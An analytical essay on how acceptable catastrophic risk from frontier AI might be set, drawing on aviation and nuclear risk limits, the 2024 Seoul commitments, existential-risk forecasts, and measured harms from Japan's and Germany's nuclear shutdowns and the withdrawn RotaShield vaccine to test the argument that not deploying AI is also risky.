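# Acceptable catastrophic risk from AI when not deploying is also risky

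## What makes a risk acceptable

Acceptable risk is the level of danger that a regulator, a company or a society will tolerate in return for something it wants. The authorities that license aircraft and nuclear reactors have had to state what rate of accidents is too high. Developers of the most capable AI systems now face the same question about catastrophic risk, which here means the chance of mass death, lasting collapse of civilisation or human extinction. The usual approach is to estimate the deployment risk, the probability that releasing a system causes such a catastrophe, and compare it with a limit. Critics object that nobody can set the limit without also considering what would happen if the system were not released. People would go on dying from diseases, wars and pandemics that it might have prevented, and less careful developers might release systems of their own.

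### Risk, thresholds and baselines

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international standards and excludes benefits from it. Decision-makers consider benefits in the next step, when they choose how much risk to accept.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe one possible form, in which a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is instead defined by what a system can do, such as give clear instructions for making a deadly and transmissible pathogen. Reaching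 it triggers safeguards or a halt.

Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because they can test for a capability, while nobody can yet estimate risk with much confidence. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. The danger a capability creates also depends on factors outside the system, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the developers' industry body, says that capability thresholds alone may miss them. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants,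 for instance when the people who would misuse a system have no access to it.

A capability threshold contains an unstated judgement about acceptable risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Koessler and colleagues would make that judgement explicit. A company would first state a risk threshold, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. In daily practice, the company would rely mainly on the capability threshold. While risk estimates remain poor, Koessler and colleagues would let the risk threshold inform decisions but not determine them.

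Any such limit also needs a baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world that already contains competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is expressed in deaths or percentage points, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also note that a baseline of competitors' models could let each company excuse recklessness by pointing to the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance, a company's own previous model and rivals' models. If the baseline rises with every release, total risk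 can increase greatly even when each release appears to add little.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration asked aircraft designers to make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable", which means no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an overall objective of less than one accident from system failures in ten million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a single kind of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher.

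US regulators of rocket launches also had to decide what a risk limit should cover. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all of them together, which hardly changed the overall level.

The UK's nuclear regulator treats a plant as unacceptable if the risk of death to a member of the public exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, and as "broadly acceptable" if that risk is below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, the operator keeps adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The ALARP rule goes back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and shipping, aerospace and American nuclear regulation have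 since adopted it. Critics say it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

These nuclear figures concern the risk to one person. Many regulators also set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, but they agree far less on what it should be, as the last two rows show. All the figures come from the review by Koessler and colleagues.

| Setting | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | What the figure covers |
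|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | – | One failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year | Death of a member of the public |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year | An accident with 1,000 deaths |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year | An accident with 1,000 deaths |

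For the same number of deaths, both Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones, which cover a different activity. Nobody can infer a general human tolerance for disaster from such a table.

Individual risk limits are also hard to apply to AI because regulators wrote them for local hazards. The US nuclear rule, for example, covers people within one mile of the plant. If a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying in it would equal the probability of the event. An extinction risk of one in a million per year would therefore meet the UK's "broadly acceptable" limit for an individual, although in a world of eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 a year.

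### How regulators chose the numbers

Koessler and colleagues find three main methods behind such limits: looking at risks people already accept, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits.

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr introduced a way to infer acceptable risk from the risks society already tolerates, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*. He wanted to measure the benefits of technologies in public use against the accidental deaths they caused. He assumed that society had already found acceptable balances by trial, error and correction, and that researchers could recover them from the historical record. Starr concluded that, for similar benefits, people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. He also suggested that people judge other dangers against the ordinary death rate from disease. Regulators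 followed his lead. British officials reviewed the risks of common activities such as driving, and the US nuclear regulator looked at those of coal, the competing way of generating electricity.

Starr warned that authority and dogma can distort what the public accepts. For catastrophic risk from AI, the more basic problem is the assumption that society learns by trial and error which risks to accept. People can't correct a mistake that kills everyone, and the record of past accidents includes no human extinction.

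The most common way to set a limit on acceptable risk is to copy an existing one. Many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that limit than it looks, because copying a limit adds no independent support for it.

The remaining method, cost-benefit analysis, puts harms and benefits on one scale, usually money. Economists estimate the price of risk from wages. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports that American workers who face a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000 earn about $61 more on average, which implies a value of $6.1 million per statistical life (100,000 × $61). Maritime regulators instead divided airline revenues, their measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of aviation deaths and applied the ratio to ships.

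Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a bad guide to the value of AI, because a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in a company's accounts. They still think cost-benefit analysis may be unavoidable, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits to copy from. Ziosi and colleagues, citing an international standard on risk assessment, call the method poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty. Both positions are reasonable, which means AI needs a method for which most of the inputs are missing.

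### Accepting options rather than risks

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, sorts methods for deciding which risks are acceptable into professional judgement, "bootstrapping" from historical precedent, and formal analysis. It rates each against seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and finds that none reliably identifies the best option. Each method considers some features of the problem and leaves out others, so the choice of method is itself political.

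An acceptable-risk problem is a decision problem. Someone has to choose between alternatives, and the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs they consider. *Acceptable Risk* (1981) argues that people accept options that have some risk among their consequences, rather than accepting the risks themselves.

A patient may agree to an operation that kills one person in twenty because the untreated disease kills half of those who have it. The same patient would refuse an operation that kills one in a thousand if tablets worked equally well. The two death rates alone don't determine which operation to accept. For this reason, Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that "there is no single all-purpose number" expressing acceptable risk for a society. *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal* (Fischhoff, 1994) later used the argument against the idea of *de minimis* risk, a level so low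 that no one need think about it. It held that risks should not be judged apart from a technology's benefits, and that the views of everyone exposed must count.

The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft is probably not a mistake. A regulator can compare the alternatives once and set a fixed number when they hardly vary from case to case, as with aircraft, because the next airliner competes with other airliners and much the same trains. Koessler and colleagues stress that a fixed number also binds a company before the company knows how its own product will score. A developer that may redo the comparison at every launch has a strong incentive to conclude that the alternative is dangerous. The case for fixed limits is weaker when the alternatives are unfamiliar, change quickly and might themselves be catastrophic. People who make the argument from inaction see these conditions in AI.

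### The argument from inaction

Complaints that safety rules neglect the danger of holding back are much older than modern AI. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, wrote that society often gives too much weight to risks of commission compared with omission, and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, from a free-market advocacy group, has it that policymakers examine the risks of going too fast and largely ignore those of going too slow. Applied to AI, the argument needs three premises:

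1. Deciding whether to deploy an AI system is a choice between options, and leaving it undeployed is one of them.
2. Whether the risk of an option is acceptable depends on the other options.
3. Leaving the system undeployed carries a risk of its own, namely the harm that deployment would have prevented.

These premises support the weak conclusion that nobody can say what deployment risk is too high by looking at the AI system alone, without also counting the risk of inaction. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which is the claim Fischhoff and his co-authors made. The third is easy to overstate, because the risk of inaction excludes harms the system would not prevent, such as a cancer death that would happen whether or not it launched, or a war it could not have stopped.

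The second premise conflicts with some ethical views. Koessler and colleagues note that criteria for accepting risk can be based on fairness, rights or the consent of those exposed, as well as on overall welfare. Someone with such a view can accept that alternatives matter when the risk is below a certain limit and still hold that no benefit justifies exceeding it.

The weak conclusion does not favour deployment. It can lower the acceptable level of risk as easily as raise it. If a system would prevent little harm, or if a safer system could prevent the same harm, then even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction may be too much to pay for it. Defenders of the argument often want something stronger, which is that a high deployment risk, say a chance of extinction of several percent, is acceptable because not deploying is also dangerous. That strong conclusion needs at least five more premises:

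4. The risk of inaction is large, and deployment would in fact remove much of it.
5. The harms on the two sides fit on one scale, and on that scale extinction is not so much worse than the deaths of people now alive that it swamps everything else.
6. No further option does better, such as waiting for a safer version or releasing a more limited system.
7. The estimates on both sides are good enough to act on.
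8. The people who make the decision are entitled to impose its risk on everyone else.

The existence of disease and war does not establish any of these. Whether a system would cure anything, and how soon, is a technological forecast. How bad extinction is compared with billions of separate deaths is a disputed ethical question, and the answer depends partly on whether people who would otherwise have been born later count. A person can therefore accept every estimate in the calculation and still reject the result.

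The assumption that no other option exists deserves particular suspicion because people usually make it without saying so. Fischhoff and colleagues found that the definition of the problem, including which options people consider, is the controlling factor in many of these decisions. A high risk looks far more acceptable when the only alternative to launching now is never launching than when launching in five years is also an option. Defenders of launching now can fairly reply that delay has victims too and that rivals may not wait, but their case then depends on how much a delay would improve safety and on what rivals would do, each of which needs its own evidence.

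The seventh premise faces the same problem that led companies to use capability thresholds. If nobody can estimate deployment risk well enough to enforce a limit on it, nobody can easily show that it is smaller than the risk of inaction, so the uncertainty that weakens a fixed threshold also weakens the case for overriding one. As for entitlement, a patient weighs the operation against the disease for herself, whereas a developer would be choosing for eight billion people, most of whom it has not consulted.

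### The Seoul commitments

Until 2024, AI companies could leave the question of what makes a risk acceptable to academics. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured a promise from 16 of them to address it. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union also declared at the summit that they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI.

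*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, held in the policy archive AGORA) records the companies' voluntary promise to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agree to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations that would cross them. If no mitigation can keep a system's risk below the thresholds, they agree not to develop or deploy it at all.

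That last clause is worded as a fixed limit on the risk from the system itself. The text gives no level for that limit and no instruction to count the harm of not deploying a system, although the same companies promise to build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges". A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or "other relevant risk factors", and on a generous reading those other factors could include the danger of not deploying.

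Companies have published safety frameworks, but these mostly don't state the level of risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company says it won't tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but doesn't define the term. The reviewers acknowledge that the science is young, but they ask the company to publish the tolerance it uses now, as a probability and a severity, since it will operate with one in any case.

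## What the risk of not deploying consists of

Anyone who defends a dangerous deployment by arguing that not deploying is also dangerous should also estimate the danger of not deploying. This risk is the harm that deployment would have prevented, and it has four parts: deaths from ordinary causes, catastrophes from causes other than AI, dangers from AI already in use that stronger systems might counter, and benefits that people would go without. They are measured in different units (deaths per day, probabilities per year, years of life, money), so the total depends heavily on how one converts between them.

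### Ordinary deaths

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is 62 million a year, or about one in 130 people. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom a dangerous operation may be the better choice. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

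If Bostrom is right, nearly all of those 62 million deaths belong in the risk of inaction. AI experts expect AI to prevent far fewer deaths, judging by *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 500,000 if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The difference is 1.15 million deaths a year, less than 2% of Bostrom's figure.

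Three diseases account for only a small part of mortality, so the panel's forecast of life expectancy is a better test. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. In a population of constant size and age structure, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy. The extra ten years would therefore lower the death rate from 1/85 to 1/95, or by about a tenth.

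Bostrom could object that forecasters have underestimated AI before, as they did in 2022. He could also object that these experts were thinking of human-level AI and not superintelligence, but this objection is weaker, because they had seventy years after 2030 in which to imagine what such systems might invent and still did not expect ageing to end.

As of late 2026, the case that AI will prevent millions of deaths rests on forecasts like these two, not on a measured fall in mortality. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord thinks that biology has probably gained more from AI than any other science. His example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. Biologists had worked out about 50,000 structures, and AlphaFold raised the number to 200 million. A structure can help a chemist look for a drug, but somebody still has to test the drug, pay for it and get it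 to patients. Many forecasters on the panel doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much against the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Others expected AI to prevent such deaths indirectly by reducing poverty.

### Catastrophes from other causes

Natural disasters are the smallest hazard and the one with the best evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits the risk using how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, because there are no past extinctions of the species to count. If natural causes would wipe out humanity at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of surviving 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has, is about one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year and one in ten at 1 in 87,000. The paper therefore treats 1 in 14,000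 as an almost certain ceiling on the yearly rate and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the likely ceiling to 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, this effect raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, because lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have a short history. The method fails only if a species needs a fixed and very long time to develop science, which the researchers consider implausible.

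An annual rate of 1 in 870,000 means about 9,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people, compared with 62 million ordinary deaths. Asteroids and supervolcanoes therefore add almost nothing to the argument that not deploying is risky. But this upper limit applies only to dangers that earlier humans also faced, so it excludes nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

There is no such record for human-made dangers, so researchers have to rely on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential such as an unrecoverable collapse, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural causes 1 in 10,000. Without AI, his total falls to about 7% a century, or a little under 0.1% a year.

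More than half of that remainder comes from two vague categories, "unforeseen" human-made risks (1 in 30) and "other" risks such as permanent tyranny or nanotechnology (1 in 50). It is hard to say how much an AI system would reduce unforeseen risks, and AI could well make permanent tyranny more likely.

Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. About four years later, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. He judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last US–Russian arms treaty about to expire. His evidence on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, but health institutions had performed worse than he expected, and language models might help more people make pathogens.

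### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's judgement is weak evidence, however careful the person. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts in fields related to existential risk and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them, first within their own group and then in mixed groups. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would forecast.

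The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, which leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the AI experts gave 12% and 3%, and the superforecasters about 2% and 0.4%.

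Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates:

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
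| Non-human causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Other dangers therefore look comparable to AI for catastrophe and much smaller for extinction. The extinction risks from the named causes other than AI add up to 0.09%, but subtracting AI from the total risk leaves about 0.6%. Either the superforecasters gave substantial probability to unnamed causes, or they were not very consistent about small probabilities.

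There are reasons to distrust both groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. Half of the experts dropped out, and few participants changed their minds. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts are probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody knows by how much.

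The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Although the experts came closer on this question, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. The results so far give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate of AI risk to the superforecasters' 0.4%.

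### Dangers from AI already in use

AI systems already on the market can help people attack computers or make pathogens, and stronger systems might help defenders stop them. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts at solving problems in virology experiments.

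The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought 18 of these risks had a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so a wave of cybercrime could qualify without killing anyone.

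These numbers measure how dangerous AI is, and they count towards the risk of not deploying only to the extent that a stronger system would reduce them. Experts expect faster AI progress to increase losses from cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if rapidly. Many respondents thought that AI favours attackers, who can use it to produce convincing fakes and choose their targets automatically.

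If that is right, releasing a stronger system increases this danger, and holding it back is safer. A developer might reverse the effect by giving defenders the system first, but the benefit would then come more from the order of release than from the release itself.

### Benefits forgone

People would also miss out on gains that have little to do with any hazard. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median forecast from the institute's expert panel is 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The panel's median forecast is also that American chatbot users in 2026 would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month. But the panel expects average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a ten-point scale, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances.

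Someone who thinks a safety decision should weigh only harms can leave out higher incomes, but longer life is harder to leave out. If a person dies at 80 of something an AI system would have cured, deployment would have prevented that death, which is already counted in ordinary mortality. An analyst who adds "ten more years of life" as a separate benefit counts the same loss twice. Longer life also greatly affects the result, because Bostrom's model of life expectancy depends mostly on the centuries that people might live after a successful launch.

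### Only averted hazard counts

Suppose the background hazard of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a developer delays a system by five years, and the system would have removed half the hazard. The chance of catastrophe during the delay is about 0.5%. Half of that risk would have remained with the system in place, so the delay adds only about 0.25%. For small risks, the general rule is:

added risk ≈ background hazard per year × share removed × years of delay

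The exact figure in the example is e^(−0.0025) − e^(−0.005), or 0.249%.

People who argue for deployment by citing the risk of inaction often skip both multiplications. Someone who cites a 10% chance of catastrophe this century as the risk of not deploying assumes that AI would remove the entire hazard and that the delay would last a hundred years. For the system in the example, this overstates the risk forty-fold.

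A slow roll-out does not change the result much. If a system needs ten years to take full effect, a five-year delay pushes the whole process back by five years, so people still lose five years of full protection, though the loss comes later. But the developer does not fully control the length of the delay. If a competitor would release a comparable system after one year, the protection would be only one year late.

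Some of the hazard might also disappear without AI. Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens in waste water, and about filters and ultraviolet light that clean indoor air. If such measures halved the danger from pandemics, a later AI system could reduce only the remaining half.

The table below shows the same calculation for the other estimates, assuming a five-year delay and a system that removes half the hazard. The yearly rates for the tournament are rough. They come from subtracting the figure for AI from the figure for all causes and spreading the remainder over the 78 years to 2100, although subtracting medians is not strictly valid.

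| Background hazard, excluding AI | Per year | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction (likely ceiling) | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Over 10% of humanity dead, superforecasters | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| Over 10% of humanity dead, experts | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A hazard of 0.1% a year is therefore a fair assumption for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. For extinction, it is two or three times the experts' figure and about twelve times the superforecasters'.

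The assumption that AI would remove half the hazard has less support. In the institute's 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 10% for one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5% for everything else. If the experts believed that powerful AI would halve the danger from wars and pandemics, the non-AI risk should be much smaller with rapid progress. The survey therefore gives no support to a reduction as large as half, though this is a rough inference from medians, and the experts were not picturing a system that its developers had made safe and used for defence.

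### Extinction and the deaths of existing people

For extinction alone, these estimates do not support the claim that not deploying is as dangerous as deploying. On the tournament's figures, a five-year delay adds between 0.02 and 0.1 percentage points to the risk, even if the system would remove half the hazard. The delay would offset that added risk if it lowered the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, and the AI experts put that chance at 3%. On Ord's figures, even a century without the system would add less than 4 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe, compared with the 10% he attributes to AI.

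Defenders of the claim can reply that the hazard may be higher in future than it is today. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he thinks superintelligence with the right goals could help to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If the hazard of extinction rose to 1% a year and a system removed nine-tenths of it, a five-year delay would add more than 4 percentage points to the probability of extinction. The reply is coherent, but it holds only if the hazard is about 25 times what the tournament's experts expected and the system is very good at defence without adding to the danger.

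The claim is more plausible if one counts deaths among people now alive. About 310 million people die in five years, which is 3.9% of eight billion. If a system prevented all of these deaths from launch, a five-year delay would cause as many expected deaths as a 3.9% chance of extinction. If it prevented a tenth of them, in line with the panel's forecast for American life expectancy, the equivalent chance would be about 0.4%. If it only reduced deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by the amount the panel expects in 2050, the chance would be 0.07%. So not deploying can be as dangerous as deploying with a several percent risk of extinction, but only if AI prevents nearly all deaths soon after its release.

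Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would kill children as well, so extinction looks worse when we count life-years instead of deaths. That difference would shrink if AI cured ageing, because an 80-year-old would then have as many years to gain as a child.

The claim that not deploying is also risky is most persuasive, and least sound, when people conflate individual deaths with human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The book's title refers to everyone dying at once with nobody coming after them, while Bostrom's version refers to people dying one by one, as they always have, while others are born. He openly adopts a person-affecting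 view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. On the person-affecting view, he can fairly put ordinary deaths and extinction on the same scale. But his result cannot show that deployment makes humanity more likely to survive, because the 170,000 deaths a day do not increase the chance that humanity dies out.

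## Cases where the harm of holding back was measured

Estimates of how much harm advanced AI might prevent are forecasts. Researchers who study nuclear power, vaccines, medicines and automated cars have more evidence, because there are records of accidents, illness and deaths involving these technologies. Their results support the claim that caution can cause deaths, although the size of the loss depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise.

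### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as a natural experiment, because it was caused by the accident rather than by changes in people's health or demand for heating. They estimated how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and then how many more died in very cold weather. Their estimate was about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 large cities they studied, slightly more than the roughly 1,230 deaths that earlier research had attributed to the evacuation around the plant.

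Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The difference is only about 50 deaths, too small to support a firm conclusion, and a later version of the paper drops the claim from its abstract. The shutdown should also be compared with the future accidents it could prevent, since it came too late to prevent Fukushima. Suppose that the remaining plants had a 1% chance per year of another accident as deadly as Fukushima. Closing them would then save about 12 lives a year, while the cold killed more than 300. On these assumptions, the shutdown looks worse than it did in the original comparison. However, in 2011 nobody knew whether the other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses, so closing them for some months for inspections could have been justified even if closing them for several years was not.

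Germany reacted to the same accident by closing almost half of its reactors at once and scheduling the rest for closure by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records of power plant operations and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An early abstract of the paper, quoted in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the toll as 1,100 deaths a year.

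These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death (70% of $12 billion, divided by 1,100), and a lower value would reduce the total cost. The estimate also fell before publication. The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They maintain that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. Simple arithmetic supports them. If the closed reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major accident, the accident would have to kill 1.1 million people for its expected deaths to match 1,100 pollution deaths a year, or 275,000 people if the true pollution toll were only a quarter as high.

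The Germans who died from this pollution can't be identified. Researchers infer the number of deaths from the amount of extra pollution and its known effect on death rates. The site of a nuclear accident, by contrast, is widely known. The harm of giving up nuclear power would have been far smaller if Germany had replaced the reactors with wind power or closed all its coal plants first.

### The RotaShield vaccine

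Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors and parents to postpone vaccination (*Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*). Federal and local health officials then ran two large investigations. The CDC estimated from one of these that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, according to its later history, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

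For American children the choice was fairly close. Rotavirus hospitalized about 50,000 of them each year and killed about 20, according to HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned*. The country had about four million births a year, so vaccinating every infant would have caused 400 to 800 obstructions. That is far fewer than the 50,000 hospital admissions, but if one obstruction in forty were fatal, the vaccine would have killed 10 to 20 children a year, nearly as many as the virus. The size of the harm was also disputed. HealthDay describes a later study of more than a million children in ten states, in which hospital admissions for intussusception fell slightly while the vaccine was in use.

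In poor countries, the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks. NEJM Clinician puts the worldwide toll of rotavirus at 600,000 young children a year, most of them in developing countries. With around 130 million births a year, that is about 46 deaths per 10,000 children. If the vaccine caused two bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants, and all were fatal because no surgeon was available, it would still save more lives than it took as long as it prevented more than about 4% of rotavirus deaths.

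The American decision nevertheless affected the use of the vaccine in countries where the balance of risk and benefit was completely different. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes those effects as foreseen but unintended. When the National Academies later used the episode as a case study in how the FDA could compare its options, they left out the consequences for future vaccine development in both rich and poor countries. A national regulator has a clear reason to exclude global consequences, since its duty is to its own public. But excluding them determined the answer, because risk and benefit were close only in the American figures.

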